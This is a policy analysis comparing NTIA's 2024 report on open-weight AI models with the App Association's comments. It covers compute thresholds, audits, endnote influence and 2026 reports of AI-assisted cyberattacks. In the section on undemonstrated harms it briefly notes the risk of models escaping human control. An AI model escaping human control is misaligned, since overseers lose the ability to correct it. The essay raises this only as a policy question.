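In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that the administration had still not published the framework and that outsiders could not be sure which models it covered. By the end of the year, industry was evidently worried about access to open models. On 2 December, Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance was lobbying Congress on the subject. The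 alliance had told NTIA in 2024 to consider specific policies only once people understood the marginal risk better.

Testing closed models first fits NTIA's idea of a runway, because dangerous abilities are likely to appear in them first. Exempting open models makes less sense under that idea, because an early warning achieves very little if the government finds a dangerous ability in a closed model but has no procedure for an open model that acquires it three months later. A voluntary American scheme for American models also does nothing about weights that companies publish in other countries.

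### Attackers with open models

By late 2026, there was also better evidence about cyberattacks, one of the risks NTIA had considered. In 2024, NTIA had judged the marginal risk of cyberattacks from open weights unclear. Hacking tools had been getting easier to obtain for years, and AI might simply continue the trend. NTIA thought the biggest near-term effect might be on phishing and similar deception, and that hackers might not want to spend time and money rebuilding their methods around open models.

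The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on cyber defence, reported in November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reported that attackers were using software that directs AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Its makers had intended it for authorised security tests, but attackers combined it with cheap, capable open models or with access to other models bought from illegal resellers. The most prominent of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission the month before.

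NCSC said that none of the weaknesses was new and that the AI agents' tools gave a typical attacker nothing that was previously out of reach. Good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. But the speed, persistence and cost of the attacks had changed. An exposed password or key that might once have gone unnoticed for years could now be found in minutes. David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, had recently warned that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

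NTIA was therefore right that AI would extend existing trends in hacking, but it seems to have underestimated how readily attackers would adopt open models and use them for more than phishing. It is harder to say whether the open weights themselves made the difference. The marginal risk was small if attackers could have bought illegal access to closed models for about the same price, but large if open models let many more people attack many more targets, even with familiar methods. NCSC's account can't settle the question because it groups open models together with illegal access to closed ones.

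It does support NTIA's advice to look for remedies beyond the weights. Restrictions would not remove the open models attackers already have, whereas an organisation that fixes its known weaknesses is protected from most of these attacks whichever model the attacker uses. That may not stay true as the models improve. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned in December 2026 that progress in the most advanced models had changed the risks for every organisation. Going by Epoch AI's estimate, open models could have similar abilities within a few months.

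## Which of the association's requests the report matched

NTIA's report matched most of the association's general requests, such as treating openness as a matter of degree and working with other countries. NTIA and the association disagreed about how much evidence of harm the government needs before it prepares for a risk. NTIA was also more willing to compel audits and, if necessary, restrict models. Very little evidence suggests that the comment influenced the report.

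The table compares what ACT asked for with what NTIA published four months later.

| Request | Report | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Treat openness as a matter of degree | Describes a spectrum of access | Yes |
| Don't use "dual-use" and "open" foundation model as synonyms | Uses "open foundation model" for dual-use models with public weights | Partly |
| Cover only models that meet the order's definition | Keeps the definition but draws on smaller models for several harms | Partly |
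| Address demonstrable, systemic harms | Recommends monitoring unlikely risks too | No |
| Keep oversight proportionate and avoid blanket rules | Advises against restrictions for now, but allows for compulsory audits | Mostly |
| Define "widely available" by the harms of each use | Defines it by whether the public can get the weights | No |
| Base thresholds mainly on capability, not compute | Keeps compute as a first filter and adds other factors | Partly |
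| Share responsibility along the value chain | Favours measures along the chain but doesn't assign liability | Mostly |
| Create a body for sharing threat warnings | Makes no such proposal | No |
| Leave open licences to the market | Makes no recommendation on licence terms | By default |
| Rely on international standards | Supports standard tests and guidelines that work across borders | Mostly |
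| Align with other federal work | Relies on the AI Safety Institute and specialist agencies | Yes |
| Promote risk-based rules abroad | Recommends continued diplomacy on open models | Mostly |

### Agreement with different aims

Some of these matches are less close than they seem. NTIA wanted measures "targeted appropriately across the AI value chain" because a remedy often works best when it is applied somewhere other than the model weights. The association was more concerned with who bears the risk and liability. NTIA excluded from its report the question of how regulation applies to each layer of AI technology, so a small firm with a medical app would not learn from it whether the firm or the model's developer should pay for a mistake.

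ACT and NTIA both wanted common standards, but NTIA also warned that countries with stricter rules might end up writing the international ones, which might then not suit American values or commercial interests. ACT recommended deferring to international standards without this caution, even though a standard written by those countries could closely resemble the "top-down" mandates it complained about.

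The two also wanted diplomacy for different reasons, though the same talks could serve either purpose. The association hoped it would discourage heavy rules abroad. NTIA wanted to spread the benefits of open models, but it also pointed out that the effectiveness of restrictions on weights depends on other countries adopting similar ones.

The report matched the association's requests most closely on coordination within the government. NTIA expected the AI Safety Institute's planned tests of leading models to help officials predict what open models would soon be able to do. It also recommended deferring to the agencies that already monitored AI risks in their own fields.

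### Compute and the two Llama models

The association and NTIA both doubted that training compute alone shows how risky a model is. NTIA kept compute as a first filter but listed ten factors for officials to consider. Besides parameters and compute, these include the training data, the range of tasks a model can perform, its results on particular tasks, and the number of people who use it.

NTIA's example of Llama 3 8B outperforming the much larger Llama 2 70B is good evidence against counting parameters, but not against using compute. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token:

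- Llama 2 70B: 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations
- Llama 3 8B: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations

The parameter count, which the association had criticised, works better here because it separates the two models. A compute threshold would have treated them almost alike.

Thresholds based on capability would not always be easier on small developers, either. NTIA mentioned Evo, a tool for designing DNA, RNA and proteins, which seemed to fit most of the order's definition but has only about 7 billion parameters. Some biological design tools have a few hundred million. A regulator who followed the association's advice to put capability first might well cover such tools.

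NTIA saw that technical progress could justify either lowering or raising numerical thresholds. If small models become more capable, a fixed threshold misses more of the dangerous ones, which is a reason to lower it. But if training becomes so cheap that a very large number of people can do it, nobody could enforce a low threshold, which is a reason to raise it.

### What counts as an open foundation model

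The association was right to worry about terminology, and NTIA only partly solved the problem. The report's glossary defines an "open foundation model" as a dual-use foundation model with public weights. That is different from a "dual-use foundation model," which can also be closed. But the definition excludes a small open-weight model that sorts emails, which many people in the field would call an open foundation model. NTIA acknowledged that the AI community uses "foundation model" more broadly.

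NTIA then strayed from its own definition in its passage on AI-generated sexual images. It attributed the harm to open foundation models, but its example was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator with 860 million parameters, less than a tenth of the definition's minimum. Someone who missed NTIA's earlier caveat about smaller models could think that "open foundation model" covers every open-weight model, which is the confusion the association had warned about.

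On "widely available", NTIA sensibly kept distribution and harm separate.

### Harms that nobody has demonstrated

The more important disagreement was about evidence. The association wanted policy to address demonstrable harms, while NTIA wanted officials to keep a list of risks, including unlikely ones.

There is a good case for the association's view. There is no limit to the number of hypothetical risks, and officials who try to monitor them all may not monitor any of them well. Any of these risks could also lead to new paperwork, and a form that takes two days to complete burdens a company of ten people much more than a company of ten thousand. NTIA itself said little about one of the order's three dangers, models that escape human control. In an endnote, NTIA called this risk "as-yet speculative" and said that it could not yet discuss it in greater depth.

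The case for NTIA's view is that nobody can recall weights once they are public. Suppose a new model helps criminals steal $10 million a month, and investigators need six months to prove it. If the model is closed, its developer can then block this use, which limits the loss to $60 million. If the weights are public, the criminals keep their copies, and the loss reaches $600 million if the model stays useful to them for five years. The investigators' work is equally good in both cases, but with public weights it comes too late to prevent most of the harm.

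NTIA has the better argument about what to monitor, because keeping an unlikely risk on a list takes fairly little effort and need not lead to any rule unless the evidence changes. The association's argument is stronger on restrictions, which have immediate downsides, but NTIA mostly agreed with it there. The two therefore disagreed more about preparing for risks than about banning anything.

### Audits and restrictions

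NTIA was prepared to make audits of some closed models compulsory, whereas the association wanted more research before any transparency mandate.

The best argument for compulsion is that a developer who tests its own model has an interest in a good result. A voluntary scheme also lets the company with the most to hide opt out. Officials who want to use leading closed models as an early warning need information about all of them. NTIA had already taken this position in a separate March 2024 report on AI accountability, where it wrote that independent evaluations provide "a check on false claims and risky AI".

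NTIA did acknowledge the cost of audits to small firms. Even a small firm that is not audited can bear some of that cost, because the developer whose model it rents can raise its price to cover an audit.

How much this matters depends on which models the government audits. Only a few large companies make the advanced closed models that interested NTIA most, so auditing those would probably have little effect on small firms that build on open weights. A small firm that publishes weights might be affected more, because NTIA also wanted criteria for deciding which models need testing before release. The association did not ask for an exemption or for public funding of such tests.

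Restrictions could hurt small firms more than audits would, because they would reduce the number of models those firms can build on. But NTIA's decision to keep restrictions as an option did not conflict with the association's requests, since the association had never asked NTIA to rule them out.

### Whether the comment had any influence

NTIA's report has 286 endnotes, many of which quote comments from the consultation. Only endnote 149 names the association. NTIA attached it to a sentence about scientists who customise open models to analyse unusual datasets. The quoted passage is about how AI could improve health care by automating the analysis of X-rays and other images. It doesn't mention open weights or customisation, so it hardly supports NTIA's sentence. It was also stock text, which the association sent to another agency that October with only an "x" capitalised.

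The association's views would have fit better elsewhere in the report. NTIA quoted Stability AI when it wrote that openness might give small businesses more access to foundation models (endnote 255), and it cited IBM when it wrote that monitoring would need international cooperation (endnote 247).

In endnote 89, NTIA quoted a sentence from the Connected Health Initiative urging the agency to support risk-based AI governance abroad. The same sentence appears in the association's comment. The initiative is part of the association, which called it "ACT's Connected Health Initiative" in a 2025 filing and described a task force on AI in health care that the initiative had assembled in 2018.

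The association and the Connected Health Initiative had apparently shared drafts before. ACT | The App Association's *Comments of the Connected Health Initiative* (2023), a letter to NTIA on AI accountability, names the initiative in its subject line but introduces the association in its opening paragraphs.

The association's and the initiative's 2024 filings on open-weight models differed. In endnote 143, NTIA quoted the initiative on how AI could help with a projected shortage of care workers, a subject the association's comment doesn't mention. But the shared sentence means that at least two of the consultation's 332 comments came from the same organisation and made some of the same points in the same words, so counting comments could overstate support for a position.

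The association's three endnotes, including the initiative, concern health care and international cooperation. None of them supports NTIA's decision to monitor models instead of restricting them.

Similar positions are not evidence of influence either. In endnote 23, NTIA quoted eight other comments on degrees of openness, including those of Google, Intel and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. It had already described openness as a gradient in its request for comment.

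The association contributed even less to the idea of marginal risk, which shaped the whole report. NTIA quoted 17 comments on the idea in endnote 30, and Stanford HAI's *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment on Dual Use Open Foundation Models* (2024) also urged policymakers to consider it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce drew on the NIST framework to argue that if acceptable risk depends on context, NTIA should focus on marginal risk. The association praised the same framework but never used the term "marginal risk".

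Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024) submitted *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute* on the same day the association submitted its comment. The institute, part of a Washington think tank, had a section in its comment on both the gradient of openness and marginal risk. NTIA quoted the comment on both subjects and cited it in two other endnotes.

Endnotes are an imperfect record of influence because officials can learn from a comment without citing it. These endnotes were also not prepared very carefully. In endnote 89, for example, a quotation from RAND breaks off in the middle of a sentence. The association's comment may have slightly strengthened a view that NTIA had heard from many others, but there is no sign that NTIA would have written a different report without it.

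### The reporting rule of 2024

The association had another chance to comment in September 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, proposed a rule to carry out another part of Executive Order 14110. Companies would have had to report every quarter if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or if they had, or planned to acquire, a computing cluster capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. The order called for information on who held a model's weights, how the holders protected those weights, and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously.

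In its letter of 11 October, ACT did not oppose the rule. It said it appreciated the bureau's wish to collect this information and asked for a lighter burden on small firms, which often end up paying for rules that apply to the large developers whose models they use.

ACT's best point was about the definition of "covered U.S. persons", which included any company organised under American law. ACT noticed that the proposal might therefore oblige every such company to report each quarter that it had *not* trained a huge model or acquired a huge cluster. A ten-person app company would then have to send the government four empty reports a year, and officials would have to process a vast number of them. ACT thought BIS probably expected only a few companies to report and asked it to make this clear. This was more useful than most of what ACT had told NTIA, because it identified a specific problem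 for its members and a simple remedy.

The letter also came with a framework that assigns tasks to each party in the AI value chain, which the March comment had lacked. The developer of a foundation model should document its safety problems and explain how others can adapt it. A company that builds a product on the model should specify appropriate uses, and an organisation that deploys the product should set rules for its staff. For a medical app, this divides the work reasonably between the model developer, the app firm and the clinic, but it still doesn't settle who compensates an injured patient.

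Most of the letter is consistent with the March comment, and some paragraphs are nearly identical. ACT again asked for proportionate oversight, alignment with NIST and risk-based rules abroad. But in March it had objected to using compute as a sign of risk, and in October it did not object to a compute threshold, probably because the threshold suited its members. Few small firms could afford to train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, whereas a rule based on capability might have required them to test their models to find out whether it applied.

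The association also seems to have relaxed its position on hypothetical harms. It accepted the purpose of this reporting rule, even though such rules collect information before anyone has shown that a model is harmful. In the attached framework, it asked that requirements "placed on small business AI developers and users" reflect demonstrated harms. This is easier to defend than its March request, which covered all policy. Under the narrower request, the government could monitor unlikely risks at the largest developers and leave small firms alone, which NTIA could probably have accepted too.

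The letter doesn't discuss open-weight models. The association could have asked how a developer that intends to publish its weights, and so has no long-term plan to protect them, should answer the rule's questions about protecting weights. BIS had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025.

In November 2025, the association commented on a federal programme to promote exports of American AI. It asked for rules that would let small firms join export consortia by supplying a single component, such as a cybersecurity feature, instead of a complete system. This time it also named a foreign law it objected to, the EU's AI Act, which it said could place overly strict obligations on high-risk systems.

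That comment doesn't address open-weight models either. ACT supported open standards, which are published technical specifications that any company can follow, and criticised the EU's "open access" requirements for app stores, but neither concerns model weights. Four months earlier, the White House had said that American open models could become a global standard, so ACT could have asked for help exporting products built on them.
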